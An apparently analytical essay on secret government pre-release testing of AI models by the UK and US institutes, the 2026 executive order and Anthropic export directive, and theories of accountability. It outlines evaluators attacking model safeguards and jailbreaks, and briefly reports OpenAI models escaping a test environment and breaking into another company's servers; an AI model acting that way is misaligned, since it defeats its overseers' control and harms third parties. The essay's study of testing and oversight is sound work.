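# Secret government tests of AI models and the public accountability of the evaluators

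## How governments test AI models before release, and who sees the results

Several governments now test AI models before their developers release them to the public. In these pre-deployment tests, government evaluators look for abilities that could do great damage if misused, such as breaking into computer networks or guiding somebody through making a biological weapon. They also try to get past the safeguards that should stop a model from helping with such things. The evaluators keep much of what they learn to themselves.

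The best-known evaluators are the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both were originally called AI Safety Institutes, and both depend on developers, the companies that build the models, for access.

Neither certifies models as safe. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* said the science was too young for anyone to do so based on an outside test. The institute's long-term goal was to define in advance which results would count as alarming. So when a company says that a government tested its model, the public learns little beyond the fact that testing took place.

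### One test from start to finish

*Early lessons* is also AISI's own description of its procedure. It was written before the institute changed its name in February 2025, and some details have probably changed since, but the broad order of work it describes is still a good guide.

A test begins with an access agreement between developer and evaluator, which developers in Britain and the United States sign voluntarily. In the first American agreements, OpenAI and Anthropic promised access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the testing. At this stage only the developer and the evaluator have the information, and neither has promised to share it with others.

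The developer then gives the evaluator access to the model, often in a version that customers never get. A finished model refuses many dangerous requests, so an evaluator who sees only refusals learns about the safeguards but not about the knowledge behind them, which a determined attacker might still reach. AISI therefore asked for a "helpful only" version, which has not been trained to refuse harmful requests, as well as the version meant for the public. It also wanted to switch safety filters on and off and to fine-tune the model (train it further). In the United States, developers also frequently supply models with safeguards reduced or removed, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

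At this stage, knowledge of the test is limited even inside the evaluator. AISI divided its staff into groups with named members and gave each group only the information it needed. It used one code name for each main AI company and another for each pre-deployment test. Other AISI staff might therefore not know which model was being tested, and outsiders might not know that a test was under way.

Developers often finish a model shortly before launch, which leaves little time for testing, so AISI was considering doing most of its work on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one to be released. AISI said it was an open scientific question how similar the two models needed to be. A reader of any later result would want to know which version AISI tested.

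Evaluators choose the tasks before the model arrives. AISI's priorities were chemical and biological misuse, offensive cyber ability, autonomy (whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions with little human oversight), the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as manipulation. For each danger, staff try to map how an ability could lead to harm, for example how skill at writing code could lead to an attack on a power station. They call this risk modelling. Detailed risk modelling can require highly sensitive information about who might attack and how.

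A common cyber test is a "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must break into a target computer system and find a hidden piece of text, so success is easy to check. Biology and chemistry are harder because nobody can responsibly test whether a model helps to make a real weapon. Testers instead ask the model questions about the field, have it troubleshoot a procedure, or run a study comparing people who use the model with people who use ordinary tools such as internet search. These tests are substitutes for measuring the harm itself, and AISI acknowledged that someone has to show that each substitute is fair.

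The evaluator owns the test tasks and keeps them partly secret from the developer to protect the tests' validity. AISI wanted "non-logging guarantees", which are promises that the developer would not record the queries testers sent to its model. A company that saw the questions could train its next model on them, and the results would then mean little.

AISI also drafted the report before it received the model. Staff wrote down the method, the scoring rules, the planned comparisons and the kind of headline claims they expected, and research directors and outside advisers reviewed the plan. Scientists call this preregistration. It helps accountability because anyone who later obtained the plan could compare what the evaluator set out to do with what it did.

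But the plan has a gap at the most delicate stage, elicitation, in which evaluators try to draw out the most a model can do. Testers rewrite the prompts, adjust the model's settings, fine-tune it on similar questions, break its safeguards, and build software around it so that it can use tools or try again after a mistake. If they do too little of this, a dangerous model looks harmless. AISI preregistered its guidelines for elicitation but not the final prompts and settings, which testers can only work out once they have the model. The evidence of how hard they tried is therefore in their own working records.

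AISI wrote that it had a long way to go before it could claim to get as much out of a model as a well-motivated attacker would, so its tests may underestimate what a model can do. Tests can also overestimate a model's capabilities if testers tune their methods on the same tasks they later score, so AISI used separate tasks for tuning and scoring.

How much elicitation a model gets depends on time. AISI sketched three levels of testing:

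- Light: automated tests that take a few days, or one to two weeks once checking and reporting are included.
- Standard: hand-made elicitation, new attacks on the safeguards and some expert probing, over one to two weeks.
- Elevated: full probing by experts and perhaps studies with human volunteers, over several weeks.

Worrying results at one level would trigger the next. AISI acknowledged that a quick test could miss a problem and end the inquiry before anyone runs a more thorough one.

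Human experts score the answers, or another AI model grades them against a marking scheme written by experts. Staff check the AI grader's scores against those of human markers. They also need a baseline for comparison, usually how well people or earlier models do on the same tasks. AISI advised against drawing strong conclusions from automated tests alone. The raw answers, marking schemes and scores stay with the evaluator.

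Testers give the developer a report before release, if they finish in time, so that it can fix the weaknesses they found. The developer may not see every finding. AISI was still working out how to share those that touched on national security. NIST reports that evaluators from across the US government may take part in CAISI's tests, and that they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of experts from different agencies who deal with AI and national security. CAISI's agreements also allow testing in classified environments. Findings can be shared quite widely within government without being made public.

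The public is the last to see the results, if it sees them at all. It may get a report from the evaluator or a passage in the system card, the developer's published account of a model's abilities, risks and tests. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on advanced models that were still unreleased, and it has since stopped publishing its reports.

### The AI Security Institute

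The AI Security Institute (AISI) dates from November 2023. It is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator with its own statute. Its staff answer to the department's ministers, who answer to Parliament. According to its website, AISI has more than 100 technical staff, including senior people who came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and its mission is to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of AI. That mission statement does not oblige AISI to inform anyone other than governments, although it has published a good deal.

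AISI is well funded by the standards of the field. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, put CAISI's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. That would make AISI's budget roughly $80 million.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that AISI has no legal power to compel a company to share a model, that it relies on the goodwill of the leading developers, and that only legislation could change this. When they wrote, AISI had just lost its early access for 17 days after the White House intervened. The reliance on goodwill also affects publication, because an evaluator that will need access from the same five or six companies next month has some reason to avoid embarrassing them, apart from any security reasons for withholding results.

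In the European Union, by contrast, Article 92 of the AI Act allows the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is complying with the law or to investigate serious risks. The Commission can demand access to the model, including its source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine providers that refuse. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require a government test before each release. In *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), the law firm Cooley also contrasts the EU's public criteria for sorting AI into risk tiers with the classified American benchmark.

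### The Center for AI Standards and Innovation

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Like AISI, it works by agreement. It is also industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research on commercial AI. The two roles are compatible while relations with companies are good, but a body that acts as industry's ally in government is not ideally placed to report problems with companies' products.

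On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already renegotiated its earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the directives of Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the administration's AI plan. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part. Whether that is right depends on whether Meta and Nvidia count, since both develop advanced models and neither is among the five companies that NIST and SecureWorld name.

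In April the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director of CAISI, then dropped him within days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that officials removed Burns once the White House realized he had worked for Anthropic, with which the administration was then in a bitter legal dispute. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reports that the department chose another candidate while Burns was still completing the paperwork, and that a Commerce official thanked him and said the department had decided on a different direction. The two accounts are compatible, since the official gave no reason for the change.

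The replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department confirmed his resignation to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on July 20. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, has run CAISI on an acting basis since then.

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. According to a Commerce official in the same report, Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to help manage CAISI. Four weeks after the Reuters article, the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former officials,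 who spoke anonymously to protect staff still in their jobs.

Critics fear that political appointees will shape decisions on matters like cybersecurity and bioweapons, and that findings the technology industry dislikes will be softened or buried. Others think an office near the president gets listened to and might get more money, which would help a body with $10 million a year. The White House official quoted by The Information said that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly and that CAISI's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions about AI.

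Both sides may well be right. A director whom the president's staff consult every week can influence them, but they also have regular opportunities to pressure the director. Neither news report contains an example of an altered finding. That is only mildly reassuring, because CAISI's reports are no longer public and an outsider would have no way to notice one. The informality of the arrangement is also a problem. With a formal line of command, Congress can at least ask who had authority to change a report. Here the Associated Press needed two anonymous sources to establish that the arrangement existed.

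### Executive Order 14409

CAISI's tests are now only part of the American system. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Anthropic had announced in April that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking, and most of the order is about defending computer systems. In the third section, which covers testing, Trump gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things.

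A classified set of tests measures how good a model is at cyber operations. The tests don't cover biology, chemistry or autonomy. A model above a certain threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, makes that decision after consulting other officials. The agencies share the assessments with developers "as appropriate".

The other was a voluntary review framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model under development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The developer and officials can choose those partners together. The public may have to wait longer than the partners for access. An elevated AISI test that takes several weeks could use up nearly all of the 30 days.

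The order makes access subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements, so the secrecy is intentional. It also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government*, a guide from an organization that places technical experts in federal offices, says the order's drafters gave NIST only a consulting role, which surprised some people because NIST's CAISI was already doing so much of this work. OpenAI and others in the industry argued that a civilian agency should handle evaluation rather than an intelligence agency. In practice, the two kinds of agency overlap. The NSA's AI Security Center reportedly works with CAISI on evaluations, and in October Reuters described CAISI as having a role in the framework. The choice of agency matters considerably for accountability because an intelligence agency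 presumes its work is secret, while a standards agency normally publishes.

The Congressional Research Service, which advises members of Congress, warned that major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or the review might be too short to find the danger. The order does not define a covered model or provide new money. The service also warned that a government collection of sensitive details about models would be a tempting target for hackers.

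Trump stated in the order that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that events have made this statement meaningless. On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which took them off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, and said publicly that the government had requested this. In July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. To the think tank, this looks like licensing without a statute, and it worries that a president could use such a power to favor friends.

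The think tank concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and there is no direct evidence that officials meant it as a warning to other companies. Still, OpenAI's own statement shows that it changed its launch because the government asked, and refusing a "voluntary" review that summer would have been risky for any company. Whether the reviews are voluntary also matters to the public. If they are truly optional, the government has to keep developers willing to take part, but if they are compulsory in practice, officials are using rules the public cannot read to decide which products Americans may use.

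Outsiders cannot read the White House's framework for testing AI models. The administration met its August 1 deadline, but *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported two days later that the White House would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the text was still secret on September 10. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) could still only list what outsiders did not know, including which models the framework covers and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, including the one AISI belongs to. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* adds basic questions about the 30-day period: when it starts, on what grounds officials can extend it, and what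 happens if it ends before they reach a decision.

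## What accountability requires of an evaluator whose findings are secret

A government may have good reasons to keep the details of a test secret, and an evaluator that does so can still answer to someone for its work. The open questions about the review framework therefore do not settle whether anyone holds the testers to account, which depends on what accountability involves.

### Bovens's definition, applied to an evaluator

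Accountability is a hard word to use because nobody can be against it. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a 2007 article on the European Union, Bovens compares it to a dustbin full of good intentions and defines it more narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences.

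"Conduct" is the element people most easily get wrong. An evaluator has to explain its own behavior, not the model's. Whether a model can break into a power company's network may have to stay secret, but the evaluator can still disclose a great deal about how it ran the test: how many days the testers spent, whether they had the version that doesn't refuse, who chose the tasks and who edited the report. Most of these facts would be of little use to a hacker.

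The forum has to be somebody in particular, such as a minister, a court, an auditor or even a journalist. Bovens does not count information aimed at the public at large, because nobody then has the job of following it up. The actor also has to feel obliged to give the account. Bovens accepts informal obligations, and even ones that an organization takes on itself, such as a voluntary audit. But an evaluator that is free to give whatever account it likes, or none, is not accountable on this definition. Much of what AISI has published about its methods is useful but does not meet the definition, because AISI could stop publishing it at any time, as CAISI did.

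Questions matter because first answers are usually incomplete. If an evaluator says "We tested the model's cyber abilities", the next question is how long the testing lasted, but an evaluator that only issues statements never has to answer it. An oversight committee also needs enough knowledge to judge the information it gets. If it learns that testers spent five days on elicitation, it needs to know whether five days is enough.

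Accountability requires only that consequences be possible, and the forum need not impose them itself. Ombudsmen usually can't enforce anything, but they expose a problem and parliament then puts pressure on the minister. For an evaluator, the consequence might be a repeated test, a published correction, a smaller budget or a new director.

A new director is not always a sign of accountability, though. The Commerce Department dropped Collin Burns within days of picking him to run CAISI, before he had done anything there to account for. In Bovens's scheme that was control, a broader idea than accountability, which includes giving orders and choosing staff and doesn't require anyone to explain anything.

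### Transparency, trust and independence

An evaluator that put every report online would be transparent, but it would still be unaccountable if nobody had the standing to question it. Bovens treats open government as a prerequisite for accountability, because the forum that holds an evaluator to account needs information, but not as a substitute for scrutiny. An evaluator could also be accountable to an inspector while remaining opaque to everyone else, if the inspector could read all its files in a locked room, ask anything and recommend the director's dismissal.

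Trust can exist without either. Developers hand over unreleased models because they trust the evaluators to look after them. That trust may be well founded, but it doesn't help the public find out whether the tests were any good.

An evaluator can be independent without being accountable. In August 2026 the private evaluators METR and Redwood Research published a long analysis of an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which opened a lawsuit over the secret review framework, praises this kind of prompt publication. Both groups are outside government, but OpenAI had invited them in, and neither has a duty to explain itself to anyone on the public's behalf. With a government evaluator, independence can even reduce accountability, because the more firmly a law protects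 the director from ministers, the less a minister can do about bad work.

### Thompson: a public debate about the secret

Bovens's definition leaves open when an evaluator may keep its account from the public. The political theorist Dennis Thompson took up that problem for government in general. The argument of Thompson (1999), in *Democratic Secrecy*, runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens of a democracy are entitled to hold officials to account, and for that they need to know what officials do.
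2. Some policies that citizens want would fail if officials carried them out in the open. Testing AI models is an example, since it works only if developers don't see the questions.
3. Democratic values therefore support secrecy as well as publicity, and neither wins automatically.
4. Officials should not settle the conflict alone. It is not enough for them to believe that citizens would agree if asked.
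5. Citizens can debate whether to allow a kind of secret without learning its contents. People can argue about whether the police should use unmarked cars without knowing the license plates.
6. A secret is therefore legitimate only if the decision to keep it is itself open to public debate.

The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. Thompson wants the debate to actually take place, whereas Kant's older test is only whether the principle behind a policy could survive publicity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a hypothetical test of this kind may leave room for actual secrecy. Officials can apply it in their heads and conclude that their policy passes.

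The public can debate the rule without knowing how officials apply it. Parliament could approve a rule that AISI withholds only findings that would help an attacker, and AISI could then withhold one that would merely embarrass a minister. The public could not tell this from a withholding that followed the rule. Rahul Sagar raises a similar problem for state secrets generally in *Secrets and Leaks* (2013). The problem shows that Thompson's condition is not sufficient, because somebody outside the evaluator also has to compare withheld findings with the rule. But if the rule is secret too, the public can't judge whether that check is adequate.

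Other critics think the argument is biased against secrecy. Mokrosinska (2018) complains that most defenders of secrecy treat openness as the default and secrecy as an exception, as though secrecy and democratic authority were opposites. *Secret Government* goes further and argues that legislators should deliberate in private. A similar argument is plausible for an evaluator, whose scientists may discuss an alarming result more frankly in private. But *Secret Government* also requires a particular way of choosing who takes part and accountability mechanisms outside the deliberations. An evaluator that borrowed the argument would have to accept these conditions too.

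### Pozen: secrets that nobody suspects

People cannot debate a secret unless they know it exists. Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, classifies government secrets by their structure, including how many people know that a secret exists. A secret is deep when a small group of officials conceals that it is hiding anything, and shallow when the public knows that officials are withholding a particular piece of information. Most secrets fall between the two.

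CAISI's announcement that it had completed more than 40 evaluations made those tests a shallow secret, at least as a group. A test that AISI runs under a code name, on a model the developer has not announced, is a much deeper secret. People who don't suspect that a test took place won't request its records, ask about it in Parliament or sue over it.

Sometimes, however, disclosing that a secret exists also reveals its contents. If AISI announced that it was running a special test of one company's unreleased model for help with nerve agents, rivals would learn about the company's plans and attackers would learn where to look. That is a fair reason to keep the particular test a deep secret, with even its existence undisclosed, for a while, but not to hide the whole category. AISI could still say that it tests unreleased models for chemical misuse, give the number of tests each year and name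 the models after release. With a shallow secret like this, people who know only that something alarming exists may imagine worse than the truth, but they at least know what to ask for.

### O'Neill: disclosure that outsiders can assess

An evaluator that publishes its findings may still do little for trust and may even add to the confusion, as the philosopher Onora O'Neill warned about this sort of openness in her 2002 Reith Lectures, published as *A Question of Trust*. People need information that they can follow and check so that they can tell when trust is deserved. Two hundred pages of model outputs and scores would be useless to nearly everybody. A single percentage is not much better if the evaluator leaves out the number of attempts, the tools the model had and a human baseline.

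*Democracy Beyond Disclosure*, a dissertation that defends openness for its own sake, concedes that mandatory disclosure is rarely enough and stresses that somebody has to interpret the disclosed information.

One reply to O'Neill is that only a few competent people with no stake in the result need to assess an evaluator's work, but they can't do so without seeing its records. Expertise also often follows disclosure, so an evaluator that waited until outsiders were ready to understand its work might wait forever. This reply seems right, and it changes what follows from O'Neill's objection. An evaluator should release whatever a specialist would need to disagree with it, to a few specialists if the public can't have it. Publishing more pages without those details doesn't help.

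### Pettit: power that people can contest

In *Republicanism* (1997), Philip Pettit describes a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could at any time. Pettit calls this domination, and concludes that good intentions are not enough to make power, including public power, acceptable. People must also be able to contest the decisions that affect them, which requires reasons they can challenge, a channel for objecting and a forum that gives objections a proper hearing.

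An evaluator can dominate people in this sense even if its scientists are honest and able. If officials keep a product off the market because of a secret test, the developer and its customers depend on the testers' goodwill. So do the people a dangerous model might harm after a lenient test, and they have even fewer ways to object.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two of Pettit's critics, answer that freedom depends on how probable interference is, so a power that officials will almost certainly never misuse takes away very little. But this argument needs evidence that misuse is improbable, and an evaluator's own assurances can't provide it. A more practical objection is that officials who think a model can write working cyberattacks may not have time for a hearing, and a company with good lawyers could use one to stall. That is a strong case for letting officials act first and hear objections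 later, but a weak one for never hearing them.

### Is a responsible minister enough?

A British civil servant might think all this unnecessary. AISI answers to ministers, ministers answer to Parliament, and voters can throw the government out. Bovens describes this chain as the normal form of political accountability in countries such as Britain. Elected ministers take responsibility for secret military operations, so they could do the same for secret tests. An outside panel that nobody elected might even make the system less democratic.

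This view has some philosophical support. *Democratic Authority and State Secrecy* approaches the problem through the idea that political authority is "content-independent", meaning that a decision binds people because of who made it, whatever the decision is. One could then argue that a legitimate government's decision binds people who do not know what was decided.

Ministerial accountability to Parliament is the most serious alternative to a stricter standard, and it is probably good enough for many ordinary secrets. It works less well for an evaluator. A minister can answer only for what officials report, and AISI restricts knowledge of its tests even among its own staff. Members of Parliament can ask only about what they suspect, and the minister may be embarrassed by the very findings he or she would have to reveal. In the United States, accountability to the legislature is looser, because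 a cabinet secretary serves at the president's pleasure and does not need the confidence of Congress.

Ministerial responsibility can meet Bovens's definition of accountability if the minister knows about the tests, legislators know enough to ask about them, and somebody can check the reply. Members of Congress asked about the tests in the summer of 2026.

### The directive of June 12, 2026

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer and went only to selected partners working on cyber defense. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, both the US government and AISI had helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

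At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying it now needed a license before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model. According to Protect Democracy, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick had sent an "is-informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell one company privately that it needs an export license. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has sent such letters fairly regularly over chip exports to China and does not publish them. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a power to impose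 interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and the risk that a product will reach foreign military intelligence. The law firm found no precedent for using these grounds to require a license for every foreign person in the world. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein thought the legal framework at least plausible and the facts murky.

The basis for the restrictions is still unclear. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter mentioned a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere could deploy the models. Lutnick did not explain why he considered the restrictions necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic said that the government had given it only verbal evidence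 of a narrow "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards.

Almost everything else comes from people with a stake in the dispute. The administration had learned that researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, had got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness".

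Anthropic replied in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that all eight of the other models it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration, including its own much less capable Haiku 4.5. If that is right, the directive makes little sense as a response to the Amazon report. But the post includes neither the prompts nor the code, so readers can't rerun the comparison. O'Neill's problem therefore applies to the company as much as to the government.

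In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, took questions from a House committee. S&P Global (2026) reports that he denied the directive was based on a phone call and said it was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, Kessler replied that another part of the department was responsible for assessments, and cited CAISI.

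That is puzzling, because Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. CAISI may have reached that view only after June 12, its earlier evaluation may have covered what the model could do once somebody had got past the safeguards, or Anthropic's summary may be generous. CAISI could clear this up in a one-page statement. The official who answered the questions had not done the evaluation, and the people he pointed to did not answer them. Bovens calls this kind of situation the problem of many hands.

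Anthropic was in the best position to contest the directive, but it negotiated instead. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that White House officials at first wanted a guarantee that nobody could get around the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, which security experts said might be impossible. The final terms were milder. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and promised closer cooperation. The government let selected American organizations use Mythos again on June 26 and withdrew the controls on June 30. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as citing an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models.

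In his letter, he reserved the right to bring the controls back. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the letter set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. Spencer Fane represented a customer that sued the government, so it is not neutral, but Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) also found no published standard for what triggered the action or what ended it. It warns that companies may become less open about weaknesses if disclosing them can lead to a recall. That would hurt evaluators in particular.

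The customer was Legion LegalTech, a legal technology company with developers in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported on June 24 that the company had asked a federal court to strike down the directive. Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never ruled on the evidence in that lawsuit.

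Anthropic's separate dispute with the Pentagon, which had labeled the company a supply chain risk, went further. It began in February, and in late August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon had acted illegally by punishing Anthropic for its criticism (Fortune, 2026). Courts can examine the government's reasons, but an 18-day shutdown may be over before they do.

Congress had few means of getting answers quickly. On June 18, two Republicans and two Democrats in the House sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026). They asked him to explain the technical evaluations behind the directive and to name the agencies, contractors or outside evaluators who had helped prepare them. They also suggested a classified meeting if necessary, so secrecy alone was no reason to refuse. On August 3, five senators still described the original concern as "undisclosed"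 in a letter from the Office of Sen. Schiff (2026). They asked who evaluates the risks, by what standards, and how a company can rebut the findings or appeal.

The directive does badly on Thompson's test. Nobody had debated using the department's private letters to switch off an AI model, although the public arguably debated that kind of secret when Congress passed the law under which the letters are sent. The House members also asked whether the department had bypassed a public notice process that the same law requires for emerging technologies. The review framework does worse. According to Protect Democracy, a White House official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but still declined to release it.

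The directive became a shallow secret on Pozen's scale within hours, but only because Anthropic announced it. If Lutnick had sent the same letter about an unreleased model to a company that kept quiet, Congress would not have known to ask about it.

Officials may still have been right about the danger. Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave some factual basis for the worry about foreign military intelligence. But even a correct decision can be unaccountable, and outsiders will have no better way to tell if the next one is wrong.

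### Five questions for any evaluator

Anyone, including legislators and journalists, can ask an evaluator these questions. The evaluator can prepare its answers in advance, and can answer them all without revealing a dangerous finding.

1. What did you test? A usable answer gives the number of tests, the dangers they covered and the version of the model, even if the results stay secret. "We work closely with developers" is not an answer.
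2. By what rule do you withhold results? The rule should be public and older than the result. It should also be capable of going against the evaluator, so ask for an example of an awkward finding that the rule obliged it to release.
3. Who outside has seen them? Ask for the name of an office. The developer doesn't count, and neither does another agency that helped with the test. Then ask whether those people could demand more than the evaluator chose to show them.
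4. Who has checked the method? The checker needs the working records, especially those on elicitation, and must be free to report that the testers did not try hard enough.
5. What follows from a bad finding? If the bad finding is about the model, the answer should say who decides what happens next and how the company or its customers can object. If it is about the evaluator, for instance that it botched a test, the answer should say who can order a new test and who tells the people who relied on the old one. Ask about both cases, because an evaluator may have a plan for the first and none for the second.

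## Establishing what has been tested and what has been published

The first thing to establish about an evaluator is what it has tested, and an outsider can learn much of this from public sources. Evaluators publish reports and announcements, developers describe government tests in their system cards, and journalists uncover some of what neither discloses.

### How to build the record

1. List every model the evaluator says it has tested, with the date and the exact wording. Include vague statements such as "more than 40 evaluations", because they give a total to compare with the named models.
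2. Add the tests that other people mention, especially developers in their system cards.
3. Look for a published account of each test and sort what you find. In a full report, one evaluator names the model and gives results. In a joint report, two evaluators do so together. Anonymized results leave out the names or pool many models. A bare announcement gives only the fact that testing took place.
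4. Note which dangers each report covers. An evaluator may publish a model's hacking scores and nothing about biology.
5. Mark a report as missing only if somebody has said that the test happened.
6. Save a copy of every page. In May 2026 the Commerce Department removed a section of its website about CAISI's testing agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft and did not explain why, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. The main points survive in news stories from the time, such as Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

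This method finds only shallow secrets. It misses any test that nobody has mentioned, so its count of missing reports is always a minimum. You learn that the list was incomplete when a new document mentions a test missing from it. Someone relying on AISI's blog, for example, would not have known that AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6. AISI has no post about that model, but Transformer found that OpenAI's own account of it credits AISI with finding several weaknesses.

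The first table covers AISI up to October 26, 2026, the date of its newest listed post, and CAISI up to late November. A dash means there is no public sign of a test. "Missing" means somebody has described a test but the evaluator has not published a report.

| Published or released | Model | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov. 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Joint report | Joint report |
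| Dec. 2024 | o1 | Joint report | Joint report |
| Sept. 2025 | Several DeepSeek models | — | Full report |
| Nov. 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 and an early Opus 4.5 | Full report | — |
| Dec. 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | — | Full report |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Full report | Comparison scores only |
| April–May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Full report | Comparison scores only |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Full report (July, with GLM-5.2) | Full report |
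| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Missing; some findings in the system card | Missing |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.6 | Missing; some findings in the system card | — |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Full report (with DeepSeek V4 Pro) | Full report |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Joint report | Joint report |
| Sept. 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Full report | — |

The second table counts publications by type. It leaves out AISI's posts about an incident in its own testing.

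| Type | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports | 5 | 4 |
| Joint reports | 3 | 3 |
| Anonymized or pooled results | 2 (May 2024, Dec. 2025) | None found |
| Bare announcements | 1 (Feb. 2024, that testing had begun) | 1 (May 2026, "more than 40" evaluations) |

### The joint reports of 2024

On November 19, 2024, the British and American institutes published a joint pre-deployment evaluation of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A month later they published another on o1, OpenAI's first "reasoning" model. According to the business magazine Raconteur, Claude was far ahead of other models in biological research, but the testers found several ways around its safeguards. Raconteur also reports that o1 did about as well overall as OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o, posed similar cybersecurity risks and had some trouble using tools.

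These two reports are a useful precedent. They named American models, covered biology as well as hacking, and included a finding unfavorable to a developer. The evaluators do not seem to have lost access by publishing them, because both companies still had agreements with CAISI in 2026. But models were much weaker in 2024, and officials could reasonably be more careful about what they publish now.

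### What CAISI published before June 2026

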